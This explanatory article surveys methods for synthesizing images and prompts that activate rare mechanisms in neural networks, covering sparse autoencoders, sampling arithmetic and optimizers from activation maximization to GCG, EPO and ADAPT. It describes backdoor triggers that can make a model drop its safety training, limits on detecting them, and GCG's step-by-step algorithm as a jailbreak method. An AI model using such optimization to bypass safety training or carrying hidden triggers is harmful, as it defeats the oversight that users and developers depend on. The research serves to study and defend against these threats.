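# Synthesizing inputs that activate rarely used mechanisms in neural networks

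## Why can a neural network contain mechanisms that ordinary data never shows?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples, and no one writes down the resulting algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that algorithm from the trained network, mostly by running the network on ordinary text or photographs and recording what happens inside. They therefore miss any part that none of those inputs activates. Input synthesis is a family of methods for reaching such parts. A researcher picks a part of the network or a behaviour, then has an optimizer or a second model construct an image or text that activates that part or produces that behaviour.

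The case for these methods depends on the claim that trained networks contain working mechanisms that ordinary data rarely or never activates. This happens partly because of how networks store information and partly because of the samples people use to study them.

### Units, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at every layer as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A unit is any component whose response can be measured, such as a neuron or a channel in an image network. Its activation is a number measuring how strongly it responds to an input. Early interpretability work often studied single neurons, but this worked poorly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Much of the later work instead studies directions, which are vectors in the space of a layer's activations.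 The further an activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly the matching concept (or "feature") is present. According to the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), some models do not store every concept as a direction, but there is decent support for the weaker claim that networks store some concepts this way.

A layer with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), that networks store more features than this by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. The price is interference. Write $w_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $x_i$ for its strength on the current input. The activation vector is then $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$, and reading off feature $i$ gives

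$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference from all other active features whose directions overlap with this one. When most of the $x_j$ are zero, the sum has few nonzero terms, and a later step that sets negative values to zero can remove much of the rest. In the smallest worked example, a two-dimensional layer represents five features, and training points their directions at the corners of a pentagon. This works well as long as the features mostly occur one at a time.

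A network can store rare features more easily than common ones, because two features that almost never occur together can have overlapping directions with almost no loss of accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such rare features as sharing a directional neighbourhood. Training may still not produce them, since a feature that helps on one token in a billion reduces the training error very little. But large language models train on trillions of tokens, so a pattern that rare appears thousands of times during training.

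A mechanism is a part of a network's computation that does an identifiable job when certain inputs arrive. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do not define the word more precisely. They assume only that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise no one could take it apart. Weights can be inactive on an input, with no effect on the output, for two reasons. The directions they read from may be perpendicular to the current activations, so that the product is zero, or the neuron they feed may stay below its threshold and output zero. If weights are inactive on every input in a sample, nothing in that sample distinguishes them from weights that never do anything.

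The explanatory post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a bicycle. Its mechanisms can be found by removing its parts one by one in every situation the bicycle encounters, then grouping the parts that matter in the same situations. The result depends on which situations are included, so someone who tests the bicycle only by day will conclude that the lamp has no function.

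### Decompositions depend on their samples

Researchers do not usually draw up lists of features or mechanisms by hand. They train a decomposition, which is any method that splits a network's activations or weights into simpler parts, learned by running the network on data. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction of an activation vector $x$ is

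$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x) \geq 0$ is its activation. Training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Both terms are averages over a sample. A direction that never occurs in the sample contributes nothing to either, so training has no reason to assign a feature to it.

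Templeton and colleagues measured some of the shortfall. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, fewer than 300 of which were active on an average token. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text nearly always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Across four categories of concept, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that were ever active, which was about 12 million in the largest SAE. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion such features. The researchers note that a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features, as "large non-capital city" and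 "in New York state" together identify New York City. Counting missing features therefore overstates what the reconstruction loses, but it is a fair measure of what a person reading the list of features would miss.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that interpretations of SAE features are based entirely on the features' activations over large text samples. If a feature has a second role that does not show up in those samples, its label will omit that role.

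Decomposing a network's weights still depends on data, although the weights are all there whichever inputs one tries. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The explanatory post points out that a rank-one piece can only write along its single output direction, however bizarre the input, so a complete decomposition puts firm limits on what the network can do. But a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and the method uses data to choose among them, favouring splits in which few pieces matter on any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the approach, defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour per data point over the training dataset. Weights that no data point uses add nothing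 to that description, however they are split.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a toy network with five inputs using only the second input. The resulting components were accurate along the directions that this input produced but "completely unconstrained" in other directions. Their method fixes this by adding a second stream of ordinary data and a remainder in each matrix that absorbs whatever the chosen inputs do not use. They also decomposed a language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed earlier, which has 67 million parameters and was trained on a subset of the Pile, a public text collection. Decomposing it on CSS code alone (the language that styles web pages) gave 1,638 components, against 9,972 for the full data. A model built from the 1,638 components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS,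 with a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of about 0.6 nats, but the divergence was 2 nats or more on every other language.

The gap between 1,638 and 9,972 is not an exact count of missing mechanisms, because narrow data also causes the method to merge pieces that always act together. Still, a researcher who had only CSS would not have found the mechanisms for English, even though they were already in the weights. The full decomposition presumably also misses mechanisms that the model uses only on data unlike the Pile.

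### The arithmetic of rare activations

The activation density of a unit is the share of tokens in a corpus, a large collection of text, on which the unit is active. If a mechanism has density $p$ and a sample holds $N$ tokens, the expected number of occurrences is $pN$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If a mechanism is active on one token in a billion, the expected number of occurrences in 10 million tokens is 0.01, so the chance of seeing it is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the expected number must reach $\ln 20 \approx 3$, which takes about 3 billion tokens.

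Samples used in practice fall on both sides of that figure. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a window of the same length to classify features as inactive. Some density estimates in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) come from 100 million tokens. Training runs use more tokens. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives 4 billion tokens for the smaller SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and 16 billion for those with a million features. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), has 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

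| Tokens | Example of use | Expected occurrences at one in a billion | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Dead-feature test of Templeton and colleagues | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | Density estimates | 0.1 | 10% |
| 4 billion | Training of smaller Gemma Scope SAEs | 4 | 98% |
| 16 billion | Training of million-feature Gemma Scope SAEs | 16 | over 99.9% |
| 40 billion | Training of the GPT-4 SAE | 40 | over 99.9% |

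The smallest samples are used to decide whether a feature counts as alive. If a feature never activates in 10 million tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it activates on fewer than about one in 3.3 million. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar cut-off for their weight components, counting a component as alive if its causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the output depends on it, averages more than one in a million. A component that is indispensable on only one token in ten million therefore counts as dead. However, a dead SAE feature need not correspond to any rare mechanism, because dead features are often an accident of training the SAE. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95% depending on the network, and every language model tested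 had at least one SAE with no dead features.

One occurrence is also too few to learn from, and a 95% chance of at least ten requires a sample of nearly 16 billion tokens. The formula assumes that occurrences are independent, but they can cluster within documents. If the mechanism fires in bursts of a hundred tokens, the sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once rises from 3 billion to 300 billion tokens. Even when the sample contains the mechanism, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have too few features to represent it. By the rule of Templeton and colleagues, the GPT-4 SAE, which has 16 million features, would need about sixty times as many to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

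Common quality measures reveal little of this. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs can do well on other measures with far less data than is currently used, but their features become reproducible across training runs only as the data grows. Studies of "rare" features also often concern features that are not rare on this scale. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that as they scaled up their SAEs, the chance that a rare feature stayed active when they paraphrased the text fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Their rare features were active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors. They excluded less frequent features from the averages because they had too few examples, and the 0.5% limit is still five million times the density in the example above.

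### Three kinds of rarity

The arithmetic applies only to corpus-rare mechanisms, meaning those that the corpus activates occasionally. Searching more data eventually finds such a mechanism, and the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to how often it activates.

A deployment-only mechanism is one that no input in the corpus activates, although people who use the network can supply an input that does. Refusing harmful requests is a good example. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on the kind of text used for pretraining generally lack good features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. Context length can have a similar effect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites an observation that SAE features learned at one context length do not carry over to longer contexts. Because a deployment-only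 mechanism has zero density in the corpus, finding it takes a different corpus, which somebody has to guess, rather than a larger sample of the same one. Whether a mechanism is deployment-only therefore depends on the corpus as well as the network, and refusal would not be deployment-only relative to a collection of chat logs.

Finally, some responses may be synthetic-only, meaning that no natural input produces them. Natural inputs come from the natural distribution, the inputs a network ordinarily receives, which researchers approximate with a corpus or a generative model. Inputs that are very improbable under this distribution are off-distribution. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and accepts 512 at a time, which makes about $10^{2407}$ possible full-length inputs, nearly all of them gibberish. The weights determine an output for every one,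 but training constrained only the outputs for inputs near ordinary text. Superposition may be one source of strange responses to the other inputs. When an input combines many features that never occur together, their interference can add up until a unit fires even though its own feature is absent. Whether such a response counts as a mechanism is debatable, and the answer affects how much researchers can conclude from a synthesized input. The response could still be harmful, because an attacker may send gibberish on purpose.

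For most rare mechanisms, nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find. Backdoors are the exception, because someone plants them in a model through training, for example by slipping poisoned examples into the data. A backdoor is a behaviour set off by a particular input pattern, called a trigger, which may, for instance, make the model drop its safety training. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues use causal analysis to trace planted backdoors to mechanisms inside language models. A backdoor normally appears only in deployment, because the attacker knows the trigger but the data a defender uses to study the model does not contain it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that methods based on activations fail when they have too few examples of the anomaly. It proposes analysing the weights directly, a method that detected a median of 99.8% of the uses of planted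 backdoors. That figure covers only triggers that somebody has actually sent. A post on the same kind of weight analysis, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, states that for open models whose history is unknown, the method can neither prove nor disprove that a backdoor exists, because the simulated traffic may not include the trigger.

The coverage of a set of inputs is the share of a network's mechanisms that it activates, and there are two ways to raise it. Corpus search runs the network on more data, or on different data, and keeps the passages or images that activate a unit most. Synthesis constructs the input, so it does not depend on how often that input occurs in data, but the result may not resemble anything the network will ever encounter. Synthesis is easiest to understand with images, where each pixel can change by arbitrarily small steps.

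## How is an image synthesized to activate a chosen part of a network?

Training adjusts a network's weights while the examples stay fixed. Activation maximization does the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Erhan and colleagues proposed the method in 2009, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, set out its steps. A researcher chooses a unit, starts with an image of random noise, runs the network on it and reads off the unit's activation $a(x)$. Next the researcher computes the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels, a list of how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter. All pixels then move a small distance along the gradient,

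$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat this 1,000 times per image.

The loop climbs to a nearby maximum, which may not be the highest. If a unit's output is zero on the starting noise and stays zero under small changes, its gradient is also zero, so the loop has no direction to follow. The researcher can avoid this by maximizing the value that the unit computes before applying its threshold.

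*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly targeted channels, where a channel is one type of neuron repeated at every position in the image. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) targeted an SAE feature of the image classifier ResNet-18 that was strongly active on golf balls. Circular shapes emerged from the noise, and then the texture of golf balls. For a classifier's output, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximizing the raw score $z_i$ of a class instead of its probability $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, because an optimizer can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

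### The best input for a linear unit

The simplest unit computes $a(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel and $b$ is a constant. This has no maximum, since doubling a good image raises the activation further, so suppose that $x$ must have length $r$. Then $w \cdot x = r\,\|w\| \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. The cosine is largest at $\theta = 0$, so the best input is parallel to $w$:

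$$x^* = r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad a(x^*) = r\,\|w\| + b.$$

Gradient ascent gives the same answer. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so each step adds a small multiple of $w$, and after rescaling to length $r$ the image points slightly closer to the direction of $w$.

Deep networks have no such closed formula, and researchers usually replace the fixed length with a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big].$$

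The regularizer $R(x)$ is large for images the researcher considers implausible, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of this penalty. With $R(x) = \|x\|^2$, the best input for the linear unit is $w/(2\lambda)$, which is still parallel to $w$.

A small example shows why this produces noise. Any image is a sum of waves, which are light and dark patterns that repeat slowly or quickly across it. In photographs, nearly all the strength is in the slow waves. Suppose a unit has $b = 0$, a weight of 3 on one slow wave and a weight of 4 on one fast wave. A photograph with the two waves at strengths 1 and 0.01 gives an activation of 3.04, of which 0.04 comes from the fast wave. The best input of the same length has strengths 0.6 and 0.8 and gives an activation of 5. Nearly two thirds of its energy (squared strength) is in the fast wave, which photographs hardly contain, and a person would see mostly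 fine grain.

Real networks behave much like this. Olah and colleagues call the result of unconstrained optimization "a kind of neural network optical illusion". They trace part of the effect to layers that skip pixels or pool neighbouring ones, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they do not have a full explanation. Zhu and Cangelosi connect the effect with adversarial examples, images that a classifier gets wrong after changes too small for a person to notice.

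### Penalties, generators and fixed spectra

Erhan and colleagues used very little regularization. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to convolutional networks trained on photographs and penalized the squared length of the image. As the linear case shows, that penalty restrains fast waves no more than slow ones. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image between steps. Both techniques rely on the assumption that photographs are smooth. If the penalty on the fast wave in the example is a hundred times the penalty on the slow one, the best input contains the slow and fast waves in the ratio 3 to 0.04 instead of 3 to 4. But photographs also have sharp edges, which the penalty weakens along with the noise.

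Nguyen and colleagues (2016) replaced the handmade penalty with a learned one. They used a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image, and searched for the $z$ that maximizes $a(G(z))$. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists as one advantage of synthesis that a strong image prior makes the network's own training set unnecessary. However, the search can only return pictures the generator can draw. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case in the older classifier CaffeNet. For the class "bee", the generator drew bees, while a less restricted method produced flowers without bees, which were apparently enough for the classifier.

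Olah and colleagues get good images without a generator. Before each step they shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount, so only patterns that survive these changes accumulate. For a linear unit, random shifts $\delta$ multiply the weight of a wave of frequency $f$ by the average of $\cos(2\pi f\delta)$. That average is close to one for low-frequency waves and small for waves that repeat every few pixels. Olah and colleagues also optimize the strengths of the waves directly, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. The rescaling does not move the maxima, but it changes which one the search reaches.

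One image can mislead even when it is clean, because a unit may respond to several things. Olah and colleagues therefore optimize several images together and add a term that rewards differences between them. For image $a$, let $G_a$ be the table of products between the responses of every pair of channels in a layer, which summarizes the image's texture. The term is

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}.$$

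A single synthesized image suggested that one channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images without eyes, so the channel seemed to respond to fur texture instead. Dataset photographs that activated the channel supported this, including one of a spoon with fur-like colouring. The diversity term can also force unnatural differences between images or add unrelated details.

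*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACO, which limits the waves more tightly. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimizes only the phases. In the two-wave example, the strengths would stay at 1 and 0.01, and the optimizer could only slide each wave to line it up with the weights. This method assumes that photographs have similar magnitudes and differ mainly in phase. Images with natural magnitudes can still look unnatural, and later tests of MACO on large networks produced many repetitive, unrecognizable images.

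### Matching the activations of real photographs

Those tests come from Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025). *VITAL* adjusts the synthesized image until the network's activations on it have the same distribution as on about 50 reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. For a class, the references are random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

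VITAL matches activations channel by channel in several layers. For each channel, it sorts the activations over all positions in the synthesized image and in each reference, then averages the sorted reference lists. It penalizes the squared difference between values of the same rank in the synthesized image's list and the averaged list. A pattern repeated all over the image produces too many high values, which raises the penalty. For inner units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit, to suppress features that merely accompany the relevant one, such as grass around an animal's ear.

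Görgün and colleagues measured how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the intended class. For the classifier ResNet50, CLIP identified it in 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 68.2%, 3.9% and 64.8%. In a study with 58 people, free descriptions of VITAL's images were also much closer to the true class. The comparison somewhat favors VITAL because it uses fifty photographs of the class, while MACO uses none.

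For 90 inner neurons of ResNet50, a VITAL image activated the neuron more strongly than a photograph from the neuron's top 50 in about 56% of comparisons, against 26% for MACO. MACO is built to maximize activation, so its constraints are the likely reason it falls short of photographs so often. VITAL's sorting discards position, and the method has trouble with complicated scenes and loses local detail.

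For rare mechanisms, the more important assumption is that suitable references exist. If no available photograph strongly activates a unit, even the fifty best patches will activate it only weakly, and VITAL will produce images like them. VITAL can therefore clarify what a corpus search has found, but it cannot reveal much else.

### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, it produces new images like those it was trained on, and many such models take a text prompt that determines the subject. DiffExplainer, the method of Pennisi and colleagues, searches over the prompt $t$:

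$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[a(G(z,t))\big],$$

where $G(z,t)$ is the image that the model makes from starting noise $z$. Every step uses fresh noise, since a prompt fitted to one noise pattern would fail on others. The prompt is "soft", a few freely adjustable vectors that need not correspond to any word. This is the method that drew flowers for "bee". When 100 students rated how well images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs, DiffExplainer scored 3.08 out of 5, against 2.40 for images made by directly optimizing an input. Its results depend on the random seed, and it sometimes gets stuck on unclear images.

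*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) limits prompts to real words. The language model BERT fills blanks in a fixed sentence, the diffusion model draws the result, and the gradient runs back through both to adjust vectors placed in front of the sentence. This takes about ten minutes per class. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes with 100 images each, DEXTER's prompts activated the intended class in about 75 images on average, compared with 65 for the class name alone. Nearly all of the gain came from the 15 classes that the classifier recognizes largely by incidental cues such as background, where the score rose from 43 to 63, compared with a rise from 86 to 88 for the other 15.

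Both methods assume that a prompt can produce whatever activates the unit. This is plausible for classes, which have names, but less so for inner features. In a later test on one SAE-type feature, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

### Guiding the sampler by the feature itself

That test is from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method, EnergyDPS, drops the prompt and lets the feature's activation $s(x)$ steer the diffusion model at every step. It aims to draw images from

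$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p$ is the diffusion model's own distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to $p$ in KL divergence.

At noise level $i$ the sampler holds a noisy image $x_i$. The diffusion model supplies an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean image underneath. The network under study then runs on $\hat{x}_0$, which gives the feature's activation and its gradient with respect to $x_i$. The sampler takes its usual denoising step to $x'_{i-1}$ and adds a push:

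$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0),$$

with $\zeta_i$ a step size. The push is an approximation. An exact correction would need a ratio of probabilities at each noise level that is in general intractable. In the experiments $s$ combines the feature's peak activation over the image (30%) with its average (70%), which reduces repetitive textures, and the push stops once the activation passes a cap.

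Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a large vision model. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the SAE, on its activations for one million ImageNet photographs and synthesized images for 100 of the resulting features. They tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most, which let them compare how understandable the images were at similar activations. They measured image quality with two automatic scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people, who did not know which method had made which images, also rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept.

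| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 96 |

The human ratings in the table are averages of the four raters' scores. The paper's summary instead gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which reverses the order of MACO and DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS ranks first in both, and all four human raters and two AI raters, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model, put it first. The raters disagreed widely about the other methods. For example, one gave MACO 2.77 and another gave it 1.02.

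The MACO row may not represent MACO as published, because the appendix describes that baseline as gradient ascent directly on pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues' method changes only phases. EnergyDPS's lead in QualiCLIP also nearly disappeared in a later layer of DINOv3 (0.428 against 0.427).

Synthesizing an image for one feature takes less time than searching ImageNet for the photographs that most activate it, which took 4,252 seconds. However, a single pass over the dataset can record the top photographs for every feature at once, while synthesis must be repeated for each feature.

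The images also depend on the diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP image-quality score fell from 0.579 to 0.479. Stronger steering moves the images further from what the diffusion model would otherwise produce. For one feature, a standard measure of distance between image sets was 0.32 between two unsteered sets, but the distance from unsteered images rose to about 30 at an activation of 6 and about 65 at an activation of 16. Stronger steering can also change what a feature appears to represent. One feature produced green courts and line markings at low activation and a tennis ball at high activation, so an image synthesized only for maximum activation would have left out the court.

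None of these experiments tests a rare mechanism. The transcoder and the diffusion model were both trained on ImageNet, and the 100 features had high activations. If a feature responds to something unlike any ImageNet photograph, the term $p(x)$ in the target distribution makes it harder to find. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". Lowering the weight of the prior makes such evidence easier to find, but it also allows the fast waves to return.

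## How is a text synthesized when words cannot be changed by small steps?

Gradient ascent works on an image because every pixel can become slightly brighter. A language model's input cannot change by such small steps, because each position in a prompt holds one token from a fixed vocabulary. Trying every prompt is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. There are about 500,000 ways to change a single token in any one of them.

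A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Embeddings can change by small steps, so a researcher can run gradient ascent on them and then replace each optimized vector with the nearest embedding of a real token. However, the resulting text may activate the feature only weakly, as Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They also mention attempts to replace the choice of token with a smooth approximation during the search, which failed on the language model BERT and had moderate success on smaller models.

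### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Most later methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. The technique comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool text classifiers by changing a few characters.

It represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the entry for the current token is 1 and all others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the matrix of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the feature's activation has a derivative with respect to every entry, including the zeros. Let $g_{jb}$ be the derivative for token $b$ at position $j$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in activation is

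$$\Delta \approx g_{jb} - g_{ja}.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give this estimate for every token at every position. Computing the exact values would take a separate forward pass for each of the 500,000 swaps.

The estimate extends a straight line from the current token to another that may be far away, and the true activation may curve in between. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and that a feature's activation depends on the last word of "she bought a car" as follows:

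$$a = 1 + 2u + v - u^2 + v^2.$$

The embedding of "car" is $(0, 0)$, which gives an activation of 1 and a gradient of $(2, 1)$. The vocabulary has four other words, with made-up embeddings.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (2, 0) | +4 | 0 |
| boat | (1, 1) | +3 | +3 |
| road | (0.5, 0) | +1 | +0.75 |
| yacht | (0, −3) | −3 | +6 |

A search that tests only the two words with the highest estimates runs the network on "cup" and "boat" and keeps "boat", which raises the activation to 4. It never tests "yacht", which would have raised it to 7. At "boat", the gradient is $(0, 3)$ and the estimated change for "yacht" falls to −12, so the search stays at "boat", a local maximum.

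Gradient ascent on the embedding itself also fails here. Starting from "car", it soon reaches about $(0.9, 4)$, where the activation is 22. No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is "boat", whose activation is 4.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023 as an attack on the safety training of chat models. It also works for any other target that has a gradient, including the activation of a feature.

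GCG usually starts from a random prompt. At each step it computes the one-hot gradients and lists the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates for each position, where $k$ is often 512. It then builds a batch of candidate prompts, each made by replacing the token at one position of the current prompt with a random token from that position's list. It runs the network on every candidate and keeps the one with the highest actual activation. The gradient only narrows the choice, so a bad estimate wastes a forward pass but does not by itself put a bad token into the prompt.

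Nothing in GCG favours readable text. Its prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find readable prompts as well. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, its objective is

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

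where $a(t)$ is the activation and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. $H$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, or average surprise per token, so fluent text has a low $H$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency.

The best $\lambda$ differs between features and isn't known in advance, so EPO keeps a population of prompts, eight in the original experiments, and gives each place in the population its own $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 10. At every step, EPO makes 32 variants of each prompt with GCG-style swaps, pools all 256, and fills each place with the variant that scores best under that place's $\lambda$. One variant can fill several places. GCG is the special case with one place and $\lambda = 0$.

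The search returns a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which it found no alternative that was both more fluent and more strongly activating. For one neuron in layer 2 of the language model Pythia-12B, the frontier included "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", with an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of 4.4 nats. The prompt at the high-activation end was an unreadable string with an activation of 6.71 and a cross-entropy of 12.0 nats. For comparison, twelve-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats.

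Both GCG and EPO often get stuck in local maxima. To escape them, EPO restarts every 30 steps, keeping only the prompt that scores best under a randomly drawn $\lambda$. Results still depend heavily on the starting prompt. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO from 60 different random prompts on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause of these local maxima is that some words consist of two tokens. Replacing either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation, even where replacing both would improve fluency and activation.

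Besides neurons and SAE features, the target can be a direction in the model's activations. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find prompts that move activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Starting from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts than starting from random tokens, without much loss of effect.

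### Beam search without gradients

BEAST (Sadasivan et al., 2024) searches for prompts without using gradients. It keeps a set of partial prompts, called a beam, and extends each one by a single token in several ways, sampling the new tokens from the language model's predictions. It then scores all the extended prompts, keeps the best ones and repeats until the prompts are long enough. BEAST is fast because the forward pass that measures a prompt's activation also predicts its next token.

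BEAST can only add tokens at the end, so it cannot improve earlier ones. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a feature that fires on a single word. A search that only appends would end up repeating that word, even though better context before it might raise the activation further.

### ADAPT and its test on 486 features

ADAPT combines beam search with gradient-guided swaps. It begins with three separate beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as append them. It then edits the best prompts for 25 rounds. Each round has an equal chance of using GCG's swaps or replacements drawn from the language model's predictions.

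ADAPT also prevents one successful prompt from taking over the population. It keeps prompts from the three searches in separate groups and reserves two places for each group's best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, up to a limit per group. A fluency penalty starts low and grows during the run, so it hardly affects the early search.

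Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT, GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They took 81 features from each of six layers, choosing features that varied in activation density, locality (whether a feature fires on single tokens or across long passages) and diversity (how many different tokens activate it). Prompts were about ten tokens long, and a run took about 80 seconds on one GPU. They scored each method by the activation it reached, regardless of how readable the text was. Each cell below gives the share of features on which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's.

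| | EPO | BEAST | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 78.6% | 84.0% | 70.4% |
| GCG | 63.2% | 56.4% | – |
| BEAST | 50.2% | – | – |

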